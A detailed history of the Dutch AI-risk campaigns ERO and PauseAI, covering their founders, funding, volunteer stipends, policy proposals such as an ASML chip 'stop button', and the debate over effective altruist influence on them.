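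Otto Barten hoped to narrow that gap with a study of how researchers think AI could cause extinction. ERO is carrying out the study with FLI and the research group MIT FutureTech, and Barten's LessWrong profile advertises a related internship.

### Who worked for ERO and who paid

Few of ERO's early members had a visible connection to effective altruism. Its treasurer, Joep Sauren, was an entrepreneur, and its secretary, Marko van der Wal, worked for a publishing house. Fleurbaay, a student in Groningen, answered an advertisement for a conference organiser. She had never heard of ERO and knew nothing about existential risk. The office was a small room in a former prison in Amsterdam. She and Barten were often alone there because the rest of the team worked from home.

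The clearest exception was Pierre Vandenberghe, ERO's content marketer, who enjoyed writing about rationality and effective altruism and later helped to run Rationality - NL. His job at ERO is firm evidence that the organisation and these networks shared a member, but he was one of about six people on the team, and Barten had founded the organisation.

People also moved from ERO towards research. Ben Bucknall, a mathematician who did fact-checking for ERO in 2021, is probably the Ben Bucknall who co-wrote a 2024 paper on technical AI governance cited in the treaty proposal. The proposal's acknowledgements include Tolga Bilge, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, who had all written on international AI agreements. Barten's ties to PauseAI, where he sits on the board, began after ERO was founded.

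ERO drew on the networks' ideas before it received their money. It relied on its founders' money and work through 2021 and into 2022, when it announced a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). ERO took the grant as proof that people concerned with existential risk supported its approach. By November 2024, its funders also included the Long-Term Future Fund and the International Center for Future Generations, according to Barten, who described all the sums as relatively modest. For comparison, SFF lists a 2022 grant of $1,274,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to one AI safety laboratory, Redwood Research. Tallinn later spoke at one of ERO's debates.

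These grants probably explain much of what ERO did from 2023 onwards, though not why it began. Few ordinary charities or companies would pay for op-eds about human extinction, so ERO had little chance of replacing its specialist funders. In November 2024, Barten appealed for about $35,000 for two major articles and ten smaller ones, $20,000 for an event and $18,000 for a policy paper. At the time, ERO had enough money left for about five months.

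## PauseAI's people, money and ideas

In the spring of 2023 Joep Meindertsma, a 31-year-old database engineer in Utrecht, put his job on hold and opened a Discord server for people who wanted to stop companies from building ever more powerful AI. PauseAI dates its founding to that May. Seven people went to its first protest, in Brussels, where Sam Altman was due to speak. Meindertsma had told a journalist that it would probably be the world's first protest against AI as a threat to human existence, and Politico ran an article about the group. In Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), he called the article fair because they were people who found the technology frightening, not professional protesters.

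Founding PauseAI took very little money, since a Discord server is free and Brussels is a few hours from Utrecht by train. If the effective altruist and rationalist networks helped at this stage, they did so through the ideas Meindertsma had picked up and the people he knew.

### How Meindertsma became an activist

Meindertsma first worried about AI after hearing a talk by Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*. He says he then thought about AI safety for about seven years, so his interest dates from around 2016. That was before EAN became a charity and about six years before it set out to start university groups, so neither the charity nor those groups can have introduced him to the subject. A joint group of rationalists and effective altruists had been meeting in Utrecht since 2014, but there is no sign that he attended.

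For most of those years he found the subject interesting and abstract. He assumed nothing would happen in his lifetime and somebody else would fix the problem. Around the time OpenAI released GPT-4, in March 2023, he came to believe it could happen soon and to him, and for about two months he cried every few days. He compared this to grieving after a diagnosis of a dangerous disease. In *Safety First*, a profile for WIRED, Meaker (2023) quotes him as saying that every goodbye to his parents or friends felt as if it could be the last.

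Meindertsma was frustrated that people who believed the risks were real did not act as if they were. Remmelt Ellen had the same complaint about effective altruists. Meindertsma thought people who hear about a danger they can do nothing about tend to deny it or refuse to think about it, so he wanted to tell them about the risks and give them something to do at the same time, such as joining a protest or writing to a member of parliament. He hoped this would make the bad news easier to believe. ERO, by contrast, set out to inform people and expected action to follow.

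Meindertsma had previously co-founded Argu, an e-democracy platform, and ran a software company. His experience of mobilising people therefore came from outside effective altruism, like that of Otto Barten, who came from the climate movement.

### What he took from the pause letter

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked AI laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Meindertsma kept both the pause and its restriction to the largest models. PauseAI's listing as an online group on the EA Forum also set the threshold at GPT-4. Under either proposal, people could have kept using all existing models.

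Meindertsma changed the proposal so that PauseAI called on governments to agree on a treaty, with the pause lasting until developers could build AI that was "provably safe". By this he meant a mathematical guarantee, available before release or even before training, that a system would not escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon.

Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, doubted that such a guarantee was possible. He argued that a model that can find flaws in computer code can find them in anyone's code, and cannot distinguish the code's owner from someone who wants to break into it. He added that nobody can prove a flashlight safe, since it can be used to hit somebody over the head. Meindertsma conceded that he had no idea how to build a provably safe system or exactly how to define one. He suggested that experts might settle on a lower standard, such as requiring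 that a system be unable to escape human control.

Greenberg then asked how an AI company should view a pause without clear conditions for ending it. Meindertsma answered that governments can lift a pause whenever they choose, but nobody can undo the creation of a superhuman intelligence. This is a good reason to start a pause before working out how to end it, but it doesn't address the possibility that nobody ever meets the standard. If Ellen is right that self-modifying AI can never be controlled, a pause "until provably safe" is a permanent ban, which governments may be less willing to agree to.

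Meindertsma argued that a cautious society should stop well before most researchers expect superhuman AI. At the time, he put the chance that the next large training run would produce a dangerous system at more than 1 per cent. The lack of such a system in the several generations of models since then does little to refute his estimate. If each of ten training runs carried a 1 per cent risk, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that none of them produced a dangerous system.

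The networks' ideas reached PauseAI publicly, through a lecture and a letter that newspapers worldwide reported on. Barten had already raised the demand for an open-ended pause among rationalists, on LessWrong in 2020.

### The article with Barten

In July 2023, two months after the Brussels protest, Barten and Meindertsma published a joint article in TIME calling for a pause. Barten had already written for the magazine, so he probably helped Meindertsma get published there. If so, ERO gave the new campaign an international audience that a group its size would have struggled to reach.

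Barten and Meindertsma begin with an AI that can do most mental work as well as a person. Since AI research is mental work, such a system could build better successors, and each improvement would speed up the next. They think this could end in a superintelligence able to carry out almost any goal. Humanity might then die out as a side effect of the superintelligence pursuing its goal, as many animal species have died out because people wanted farmland.

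AI companies hope to prevent this through alignment, which means giving the system values that match ours. The article raises two objections to relying on it. First, people disagree about values, and a textile worker in Bangladesh may want something quite different from Sam Altman. Second, researchers can't yet make even present systems reliably pursue the goal they were trained on outside the laboratory. People usually solve such problems by trial and error, but there might be no second attempt with a superintelligence.

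The two men therefore wanted governments to prohibit the training of any model likely to exceed GPT-4. Regulators would judge this by the amount of computation used in training, and tighten the limit as algorithms became more efficient. The United States and Britain could act first because the leading companies were there. A treaty would follow, perhaps at the British summit that autumn, and later a system for monitoring powerful hardware. Development could resume once regulators were convinced that a model would not set off an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. Going beyond that point would require a decisive solution to alignment and some way of reconciling people's values. A regulator's judgement is easier to imagine in practice than the mathematical proof it replaces, but the plan adds the political problem of reconciling values, which no society has solved.

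When Barten reposted the article on the EA Forum, a reader criticized its comparison between fighting a superintelligence and playing chess against Magnus Carlsen. He argued that we know Carlsen would win because he has won so many games, and that chess players start with equal pieces. He said he could easily beat a strong chess program if he took away its queen, and that an angry bear would beat him in a cage despite his PhD. Another reader replied that an AI would start with other advantages, including far greater speed and most of the world's written knowledge. The first reader has the stronger argument about the analogy, because it assumes an even start. The argument for a pause still holds, because it requires only a serious chance that humanity would lose.

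Much of the article's material comes from effective altruists and people close to them. It relies on Toby Ord for the ranking of extinction risks. It also quotes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as saying that nobody he had met in an AI laboratory put the risk from training a next-generation model below 1 per cent.

### The board and the volunteers

PauseAI had no legal entity of its own for its first nine months, then became a registered foundation in February 2024. Its *Legal information* lists Meindertsma as chairman, Michiel van den Ingh as treasurer and Barten as secretary, all unpaid. The same three still formed the board in 2026.

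Barten's years on LessWrong make him the strongest personal link between PauseAI and the older networks. But PauseAI had already held protests in several countries when he joined its board, so his seat is evidence that the two campaigns worked closely together but only weak evidence of how PauseAI began. Van den Ingh's name does not appear among the organisers of EAN, the student groups or the rationalist meetups.

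According to Meindertsma, who wanted a more varied group, the early protesters were mostly AI engineers, software engineers and others with technical backgrounds. Such people were more likely than most to have read LessWrong or taken an AI safety course, but also to have used GPT-4 at work and been shaken by it, so their professions don't show where their concern came from.

Sophie Wucherer, a volunteer who was PauseAI's community manager by 2024, had run and expanded an effective altruist group in Maastricht. At PauseAI she supported local groups, which is much the same work. EAN may well have helped her Maastricht group during its expansion of 2022. Hers is the best-documented case of someone bringing skills from Dutch effective altruism to PauseAI. She managed PauseAI's growth a year or so after Meindertsma had started it.

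PauseAI's German chapter finds leaders for new local groups among its own volunteers or by approaching effective altruist and AI safety communities. An experienced volunteer then plans the first event with each new leader and travels to their city to help hand out flyers.

In 2026 EA Amsterdam, a local effective altruist group, hosted a talk on pausing AI, even though effective altruists disagree about protest. By then PauseAI was about three years old and had chapters on several continents.

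### The Dutch chapter and the "stop button" in Veldhoven

PauseAI began in the Netherlands, but the country is now a small part of the movement. In early 2026 PauseAI named the leaders of ten national chapters outside Britain on its website, from Germany to Nigeria, and none was Dutch. Longterm Wiki, a less reliable source, lists the Netherlands among 16 chapters. A Dutch chapter therefore probably exists, but Meindertsma is still the most visible Dutch campaigner.

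His recent argument is about ASML, the Veldhoven company that is the only one able to make the machines for printing the most advanced computer chips. Omroep Brabant's *Actiegroep over ontsporende AI*, which draws on an RTL Nieuws investigation, reports his proposal that only chipmakers who accept international rules on AI should be able to buy these machines. The Dutch government could enforce this by refusing export licences. Inspectors would also track the chips, much as they now track uranium.

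For an emergency, he pointed to a more drastic option, the remote switches in ASML's machines, which give the Netherlands what he called an international stop button on the production of new AI chips.

Bram Nauta, a chip expert at the University of Twente, compared pressing the button to firing a nuclear weapon, because cars, telephones and many other products need chips too. Paul Verhagen, who studies technology and geopolitics, warned that the United States could retaliate by cutting ASML off from American banks or from dollars. Meindertsma acknowledged that existing chips would keep working. The button could therefore slow down the next generation of data centres but not stop a dangerous model already running in the present ones. Export licences are the more practical half of his proposal, but even those would need American consent or a government willing to act without it.

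Meindertsma had made the general argument two years earlier, when he told Greenberg that Nvidia designs most AI chips, one Taiwanese company makes them, and that company depends on ASML. A pause could therefore be enforced on countries and companies that didn't want one. This gives Dutch campaigners something concrete to ask of their government, which has no leading AI laboratory to regulate.

### One large gift

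In 2024 PauseAI sought €42,000 on Manifund, the crowdfunding site that AI Safety Camp also uses. The money would pay 20 local organisers €2,100 each for a year. In return, each would hold at least six events, of which at least three had to be protests, flyering sessions, letter-writing workshops or similar events. At the time PauseAI had around 2,000 members and 100 registered volunteers, and individual donors supplied about 80 per cent of its income, according to Manifund's *Help the largest AI activist group grow*.

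The appeal raised $93,574. Manifund's ledger lists 16 gifts, with a median of $100. The largest was $85,500, or 91 per cent of the total, and almost certainly came from Greg Colbourn. He wrote under the appeal that he had given $90,000 minus Manifund's fees, and Meindertsma thanked him. A 5 per cent fee would leave exactly $85,500.

The table assumes an exchange rate of $1.05 to the euro, roughly the rate at the end of 2024.

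| | Amount | Full stipends it could pay |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's goal | €42,000 | 20 |
| All 16 gifts | about €89,100 | 42 |
| The 15 smaller gifts | about €7,700 | 3 |

Colbourn wanted PauseAI to use his gift first to complete the stipend fund and then to hire new staff. At the assumed rate, this left about $49,500 for staff. PauseAI later hired two contractors, who helped organise its first training conference in 2025, and Colbourn's money may have paid for part of their work.

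Colbourn belongs to the effective altruist movement and founded the EA Hotel in Blackpool, where people working on the movement's causes could live cheaply. But he gave the money because he disagreed with the movement's funders. He wrote that the big funders in AI safety were still concentrating on technical research, which he thought was very unlikely to succeed in time. Arguing that "there's no point being rich when the world ends", he urged other people with at least a million to make similar gifts to PauseAI.

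Other donors reasoned in recognisably effective altruist terms. Michael Dickens thought that public advocacy was more neglected than technical research, which was unlikely to succeed soon enough, and that PauseAI was the only group doing such advocacy. He thought it was too early to say whether PauseAI did it well, but considered the group a good bet. Michaël Trazzi found €2,100 a year cheap for the work a volunteer could do. He noted that PauseAI seemed to have held few protests in 2024, and thought none had drawn 100 people to one place. He gave a small sum at first. Lucie Philippon worried about misleading, attention-seeking messages from PauseAI's French chapter.

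By mid-2026 PauseAI had operated for three years on less than $600,000. The appeal therefore provided at least 15 per cent of its budget over that period, and Colbourn alone at least 14 per cent. Longterm Wiki gives a higher total of $715,000 by December 2025. Both figures may be right, because the higher one is for money raised, the lower one is for money spent, and PauseAI still had some money in the bank.

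Colbourn's gift made a large difference to this one appeal, which would have paid for only three organisers without it. The gift came about a year and a half after the first protest, so it helps explain how PauseAI could support local groups, but not why Meindertsma started one.

### Volunteer stipends under Dutch law

PauseAI could pay such small sums because Dutch tax rules let a non-profit give volunteers an allowance, called a *vrijwilligersvergoeding*, that is tax-free up to set limits. *Volunteer stipends*, a post on PauseAI's Discord server, gives the limits as €5.50 an hour for people aged 21 or over, €210 a month and €2,100 a year.

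PauseAI set the stipend at the annual maximum and expected an average of eight hours' work a week in return. That works out to 416 hours a year at €5.05 an hour, less than half the Dutch minimum wage. Paying the full €5.50 an hour would cost €2,288, which is above the annual limit.

The stipend also has to cover expenses. PauseAI warns volunteers that it cannot legally reimburse travel, flyers or events on top. An organiser who spent €500 on these would have €1,600 left, or about €3.85 an hour. Whoever drafted the scheme saw this as an advantage, because a fixed payment removed the need to handle receipts, which took a lot of time. A written agreement would also let PauseAI set guidelines for organisers and might encourage them to hold promised events.

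Volunteers outside the Netherlands could also apply, except American citizens and residents, whom PauseAI US looked after. The Dutch exemption did not protect foreign volunteers from tax in their own countries, and the scheme's author asked other members for advice on each country's rules. Foreign organisers were thus limited to the small payments that Dutch law exempted, with no guarantee that they would be tax-free at home. The allowance would not have covered rent in Utrecht, but it was still useful to volunteers and suited an organisation that wanted many part-time organisers more than a few employees.

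### A new leadership and a shortage of money

Until December 2025, about 20 people shared in directing PauseAI, and a different selection of them came to each meeting. A small paid team then replaced them, led by Maxime Fournes, a former AI engineer who had worked full-time and unpaid for two years, mostly on building up the French chapter. PauseAI lists two other executives, Irina Tavera for organising and Jonathan Moody for communications. Meindertsma, the Dutch founder, and two compatriots no longer run the organisation but still supervise the executives through the board, which Meindertsma chairs.

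Much of its activity had moved abroad before that. In February 2026, Fournes spoke as chief executive at a march in London, the largest AI protest in Britain up to then. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group whose founders include a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug is also concerned with the harm AI does now, so the partnership connected PauseAI with people well beyond Bostrom's readers.

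The Dutch foundation had paid for some of this foreign work. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, wrote that PauseAI Global had covered all of his chapter's staff costs and other expenses, which had risen to about £100,000 a year, but could continue only until the end of June 2026. Under the new federal structure, national chapters are separate legal entities and raise their own money. PauseAI UK had about three months of funds left when it launched its own appeal on Manifund, *Core funding for PauseAI UK*.

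The global organisation was also running short of money. In June 2026 it warned the EA Forum and LessWrong communities, from which Colbourn's gift had come, that its funds would last only until October. It needed $300,000 a year to keep its executives and hold two training conferences. With about $1 million a year it could hire more staff and start chapters in Asia, and it had a plan for spending $3.5 million. Even $300,000 was half of what PauseAI had spent in its first three years.

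One reader asked whether local organisers knew that the central organisation might close. Fournes replied that the appeal was a way of telling them, though he did not want to alarm people more than necessary. He had just heard of a large donation that would keep PauseAI going for about two more months. If the money ran out, he planned to go back to relying on volunteers.

The two months would take PauseAI to about December. In September, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation set off a wave of interest in AI safety, Fournes urged people in the field to drop everything for a few days and contact journalists and politicians, adding that PauseAI lacked the capacity to do all the work itself. Sabah's *Yapay zeka uzmanından dünyayı sarsacak uyarı*, an interview that looks back on cyberattacks in October, still describes him as the head of PauseAI. Clubic's *Une marche pour arrêter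 la course l’IA va traverser Paris* reports that the French chapter called a march in Paris for 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one. Berliner Zeitung's *Das könnte das Ende der Menschheit sein* adds that the German chapter joined the protests that day, which by the group's own count took place in 17 cities. Both chapters could have done this with little help from the central organisation, since the French one has more than a hundred paying members and its own staff.

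## The dispute over effective altruist influence on the Dutch debate

On 30 November 2023, four weeks after the Bletchley Park summit, the weekly magazine *De Groene Amsterdammer* published *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* ("Runaway superintelligence"; van Heezik, 2023), a long article about the movement that warns of human extinction from AI. Van Heezik described a strong lobby, funded mostly by effective altruists, that already influenced policy in Britain and the United States. Critics he quoted thought its message mainly suited the big technology companies. If the lobby in the Netherlands is similar, ERO and PauseAI publicly represent a wealthy network.

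### What De Groene claimed

Van Heezik's British evidence began with a speech on 26 October 2023, in which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted a statement by scientists and technology executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Politico had reported that people who worried about existential risk had influenced him. His government had put its AI taskforce under Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur who wanted to slow the race to "God-like AI". But Sunak promised not to rush into regulation, and van Heezik thought this would attract companies that wanted to avoid the European Union's AI Act.

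Van Heezik again relied on Politico for his account of the United States. Open Philanthropy funded organisations such as the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which supplied experts to politicians. Some of these experts influenced policy or even drafted legislation. He argued that the many steps between a donor and a law make it hard to trace the technology industry's influence.

Van Heezik's claims about the Netherlands were much smaller, and he named no Dutch minister, official or law that the movement had influenced. He reported that Jaan Tallinn was funding ERO, that Barten worked there full-time, and that Barten and Meindertsma said Nick Bostrom's lectures had influenced them. He also described a petition that Meindertsma had helped start that June. Van Heezik's main Dutch critic was Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at TU Delft, and Meindertsma answered him. Van Heezik quoted nobody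 from EAN.

Van Heezik got some of the Dutch details wrong. He listed Tallinn as a co-founder of ERO as well as a funder, but Barten started it without outside money. He also called Barten a student, although Barten was an engineer who had already founded a company. Together these mistakes make ERO look like a local branch that a billionaire opened and gave to a student to run.

### Earlier critics and the 2026 event in The Hague

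Dutch writers had been criticising effective altruism for at least a year. Daemen (2022) warned readers of the philosophy blog Bij Nader Inzien about "all too effective altruists" in *Wees gewaarschuwd voor al te effectieve altruïsten*, five weeks before FTX went bankrupt. By May 2023 EAN knew of critical pieces in the newspaper NRC, the magazine Vrij Nederland and Jacobin Nederland, and its board had replied in NRC. PauseAI was only just starting then, so these critics were writing before effective altruism could be held responsible for a Dutch protest movement.

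Other coverage was friendlier. EAN was pleased with a cover story in a major weekly, twelve-page and four-page features in newspaper supplements, and Rutger Bregman's articles.

The argument had become more philosophical by 17 April 2026, when a Dutch research programme on the ethics of disruptive technologies held an afternoon event called "Doing Good in the Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy". According to the University of Twente's announcement, TU Delft hosted the event at its campus in The Hague. The speakers included the philosophers Alice Crary, of the New School for Social Research and Oxford, and Ingrid Robeyns, of Utrecht University.

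Crary's talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (Crary, 2026) began with effective altruism's habit of treating a gift as an investment and looking for the largest measurable return. She objected that this draws attention away from how some people became rich and others poor. Longtermists extend the calculation to a future in which vast numbers of digital descendants might live for billions of years. On that scale, building safe human-level AI can look like the most important philanthropic project. The harm that AI companies do today, from exploiting workers to using enormous amounts of energy, then looks minor.

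Crary also disputed the usual history, in which longtermism grew out of effective altruism. She pointed out that Bostrom had argued in 2003 that protecting humanity's future in space should be the top moral priority, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky had written about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before the movement took that name. The Dutch record only partly fits her account. Rationalists and effective altruists shared a group in Utrecht from 2014, but they advertised evenings on charity and careers, not AI.

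Robeyns's objection starts with the donors' wealth. According to Flax Foundation's *Prof.dr. Ingrid Robeyns*, she argues in her Dutch book *Rijkdom* (Wealth) that being excessively rich is morally objectionable. In *Should Billionaires Be Banned?*, Keen (2025) interviewed her about whether extreme wealth is compatible with democracy. Visions for the Future's *Robeyns on what philanthropists should do in this world* (2026) announced her subject in The Hague as philanthropy in general. Her argument about wealth applies to Tallinn whether he pays for a warning about AI or for a hospital. It gives a reason to worry about who decides which causes get money, but it has no bearing on whether the warning is true.

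Crary and Robeyns raise questions that go far beyond two small Dutch campaigns, and Crary mentioned neither campaign in her talk. Three narrower criticisms apply to the campaigns: that money gives effective altruists hidden influence, that talk of extinction helps AI companies, and that such talk distracts from the harm AI already does.

### Hidden influence

The sums are large internationally. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an earlier essay by Crary, says that groups linked to effective altruism direct more than $400 million a year. In The Hague, she said that the Future of Life Institute had received $14 million from Elon Musk and $650 million from Vitalik Buterin, who helped create the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

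Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote the position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based outside the Netherlands. It describes how an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Loi and colleagues call this proof of a direct channel of influence. It is good evidence of access, but to show influence they would also need to know what the adviser recommended and whether Heinrich would have acted differently without him.

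De Groene reports no comparable Dutch case. The closest is Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz's motion for more AI safety research, but nothing firmly links it to ERO. EA Netherlands' own plans are mostly about people. It describes its target groups as newcomers, organisers, and researchers and practitioners, and offers newcomers courses, events and media. It also showed some interest in government by helping to set up Polly, which is a discussion group on politics and policy rather than a lobby.

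The Dutch funding is not very hidden either. Barten has publicly named ERO's funders, and Manifund lists the donors to PauseAI's largest appeal. The amounts are also small. PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, which is under 0.2 per cent of the $336 million that Loi and colleagues say Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. A rich network that wanted an organisation to represent it publicly in the Netherlands could have given it much more money.

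But small grants can matter a lot to small organisations. ERO had few other sources of money, so its funders helped ensure that Dutch readers kept hearing from it. Van Heezik pointed out that Tallinn, who owns part of Anthropic, could profit if public concern about safety favoured a company that advertises its caution. This conflict of interest is relevant to judging ERO's work. But it is weak evidence that ERO changed its message to suit him, since Barten had asked on LessWrong about postponing human-level AI before Tallinn's money arrived.

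Van Heezik himself warned that the funding does not prove a conspiracy, since the billionaires compete with each other. John Q (2023) gave a more general reply in *In defence of effective altruism*, on Crooked Timber, the group blog for which Robeyns also writes, arguing that rejecting a claim because someone bad believes it is the worst kind of personal attack. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, similarly argues that people can share the movement's basic goals while disagreeing about how to carry them out. Both are right that a donor's character cannot make an argument false, but they do not answer the complaint about influence, because a true argument can still get more attention than it deserves when its supporters have more money.

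### Help to AI companies

Dobbe told van Heezik that superintelligence is a convenient subject for technology companies because it shifts attention from present problems to possible future ones, which helps them avoid regulation. The columnist Brian Merchant saw talk of superintelligence as a cunning marketing tactic, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful.

Companies and governments have given these critics some good evidence. TIME found that while Sam Altman was talking to politicians about the risks of AI, OpenAI was lobbying the European Union and succeeded in keeping ChatGPT out of the "high risk" category of the AI Act. Sunak took extinction seriously but chose research over early regulation, which shows that a government can respond to a warning about the distant future by doing little about the present.

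Loi and colleagues suggest that companies would like such warnings because worrying about extinction costs them nothing in the near term. They reason that profits are safe if AI stays controllable, and that nobody will be left to care about profits if it does not. This is plausible when a company responds by paying for safety research, but not when the response is a pause, which would stop the company from selling its next model.

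In 2023 the Dutch campaigners Barten and Meindertsma wanted governments to ban training models likely to exceed GPT-4, and PauseAI protested at the summit where Sunak posed with Altman. A critic could reply that such a ban would have protected OpenAI's position, since rivals could have matched GPT-4 but not surpassed it. OpenAI would probably still have considered the ban a bad deal, because its value depended on models it had not yet built.

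Crary's argument has a similar difficulty. She describes the fear of AI as part of the ideology that protects the companies, but her example of an extreme "doomer" is Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research altogether. She also observes that AI leaders moved from fear to enthusiasm during Donald Trump's second term. If talk of extinction had protected the companies so well, their leaders had little reason to give it up, although a friendlier government may have made it unnecessary.

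Dobbe's technical criticism also applies more to the companies than to the campaigners. He said that people worried about extinction expect to solve the problem through alignment, which means building human values into the system. In his view, nobody can make a machine safe that way, because there is no such thing as a safe atomic bomb or even a safe hammer. Safety depends on how people use a thing and in what setting, as engineers who study accidents have long known. But four months earlier, Barten and Meindertsma had argued in TIME against relying on alignment. They and Dobbe agree that companies cannot be trusted to make the machine safe by themselves, but disagree about which dangers deserve government attention.

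### Distraction from present harms

In van Heezik's article, Dobbe and several foreign researchers complained that predictions of extinction distract from harm that AI already causes. Their examples included worker exploitation, data theft, floods of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

Loi and colleagues make this argument most carefully. They accept that long-term risks matter, but object to how longtermists multiply a small chance of extinction by the number of all future lives. They argue that someone who reasons this way can never treat algorithmic discrimination as equally urgent, however severe it is. In their view, the calculation also leaves no room for rights, which benefits to other people are not supposed to outweigh.

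The best reply is that the case for worrying about extinction does not depend on counting future generations. Meindertsma feared for people alive now. There are about eight billion of them, so a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone in the coming decades amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives.

The reply works only if the 1 per cent is a meaningful probability. Loi and his co-authors contrast it with the probability of a coin landing heads, which anyone can check by tossing the coin many times. Nobody can do that with human extinction, so surveys of AI scientists collect personal judgements, and the precise-looking numbers obscure how little anyone knows. Dobbe similarly objected that there was no scientific evidence for the extinction scenarios. Meindertsma asked in reply how much that mattered, given how serious the risks were. This is a fair argument for research and caution,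 but by itself it would justify precautions against any disaster someone can imagine, so campaigners also need a reason to think that this one is likelier than others.

Meindertsma gave an example of AI risk that does not depend on superintelligence. He told van Heezik that he was most worried about AI that finds security flaws better than a good hacker, because anyone could then use it to write a virus that disabled most of the world's devices and, with them, food supplies. The example also avoids one of Crary's objections. She doubts that language models will acquire agency, by which she means the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, but a program can shut down a hospital's network without that ability.

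Whether the campaigns distract people is a separate, factual question. The experiments with headlines about catastrophe found no such effect on readers, but they did not measure any effect on donors' money or civil servants' time, which are easier to use up than readers' concern.

The June 2023 petition "Politiek, neem controle over AI" (Politicians, take control of AI) is the best Dutch document on the question. Its signatories included the writers Bas Heijne and Sander Schimmelpenninck. Meindertsma's first version gave more space to existential risk. He told van Heezik that fewer people would have signed that version, so the initiators mainly emphasised prejudice, disinformation and threats to privacy. Meindertsma was worried about extinction, but he helped to publicise the problems that he was supposedly distracting people from.

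The campaign could also be read as using popular concerns to bring in an unpopular one, and Meindertsma admitted that the change was tactical. But the published text still mentioned existential risk, so signatories could see it and decide for themselves. Waag Futurelab and Bits of Freedom, two of the best-known Dutch organisations for technology and human rights, refused to sign. Van Heezik attributed this to how "allergic" such organisations were to the subject.

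That refusal hurt both sides. Loi and colleagues suggest that human rights violations could leave democracies too weak to cooperate against an existential threat. If so, people campaigning against extinction would serve their own goal by supporting Bits of Freedom. Bits of Freedom could also use allies who want to restrict the same companies.

### The opposite complaint

Some campaigners whom Dutch critics accused of serving an effective altruist lobby were critical of effective altruists themselves, saying they served AI companies. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which is separate from the Dutch foundation, gives the harshest account. She was an effective altruist organiser for a decade, including at Harvard, and left a job at Rethink Priorities to campaign for a pause.

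Around the end of 2025, Elmore told effective altruists that she no longer considered herself one. She said the movement had once admired people who did unglamorous work for others, and now admired people who worked at AI companies. Effective altruists had stayed away from her protests and then dismissed a pause because the protests were small. She predicted that the movement would split into supporters and opponents of the AI industry.

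Elmore was angriest with Open Philanthropy. In 2023 it told her why it was not exploring a pause, but its reasons made no sense to her, and she came to believe it was protecting Anthropic. She offered no document to support this. Open Philanthropy's financial and family ties to Anthropic, which had already made student organisers in Groningen uneasy, are consistent with her suspicion. But a funder without such ties might also have refused if it expected protest to fail or to make officials less willing to listen.

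One effective altruist replied to her that reasonable people disagree about how the public would receive a pause movement, how much safety work is possible inside the companies and how likely a catastrophe is. Another asked for figures on what her campaigning had achieved and what it had cost. A third pointed out that forum users had ranked PauseAI US very highly in a donation vote the year before, although it narrowly missed the prize money, and that many of her posts were popular. Several thought she was insulting people who might have joined her.

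Elmore replied that her critics misunderstood how protest works. They judged a pause campaign a failure unless it won a complete international halt, whereas she thought every increase in public support made smaller safety measures easier to pass. One critic agreed that a large movement would be a success even without a full pause, so the two were closer, at least on strategy, than their tone suggested.

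Other effective altruists think the movement is too hostile to AI companies. One founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to speed up AI, complained that slowing AI down had become a "sacred" value among effective altruists, and Elmore publicly called him a sellout and a traitor. Some effective altruists defended his right to disagree, while others thought he had damaged trust by moving from a research group with AI safety funding to a company with the opposite aim. Because the movement includes both Elmore's donors and a founder of Mechanize, it would struggle to lobby for a single position on AI.

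Remmelt Ellen, the closest Dutch counterpart to Elmore, left the movement with much the same complaint. Jelle Donders was also worried about OpenAI but did not break with the movement.

Meindertsma was much less hostile than Elmore and did not treat effective altruists inside the industry as enemies. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and, until he returned a few days later, replaced him with Emmett Shear, whom van Heezik describes as an effective altruist. Meindertsma called Shear's appointment "very good news". He saw the struggle as one between people who wanted to make money and scientists who were worried.

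The Dutch dispute may have stayed milder partly because none of the leading AI companies is Dutch, so fewer organisers had friends who worked for one. Campaigners and effective altruists also kept working together, including on the search for a national director and EA Amsterdam's talk on pausing AI.

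## Why public campaigning started in the Netherlands

The Dutch campaigns stand out mainly because they began early. Otto Barten started ERO a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023, was probably the first anywhere against AI as a threat to human existence. But the Netherlands never became the centre of the movement, as Britain has since had larger protests and its campaigners have had at least as much contact with politicians. An explanation therefore has to account for the campaigns' early start in the Netherlands rather than their later size.

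### Early but small

Whether the Netherlands came first depends on what counts as a campaign. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American organisation, had published an open letter on AI by 2015, and Fortune reports that its letter of March 2023 inspired PauseAI's name. If open letters count, campaigning began in the United States. ERO and PauseAI come first only under narrower definitions, ERO as an organisation that exists to warn the general public about extinction and PauseAI as a group that holds street protests about it. Similar efforts elsewhere may have gone unrecorded.

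Meindertsma remembers seven people at PauseAI's first protest, while Volpicelli (2023), who reported on it, counted five members of the group outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. One carried a placard calling a 10 per cent risk of extinction unacceptable. Two years later, PauseAI's largest protest in Britain had still drawn fewer than 50 people. About 300 people joined a London march in February 2026 that PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest up to then. PauseAI brought about 150 of them, and its partner, Pull the Plug, brought the rest.

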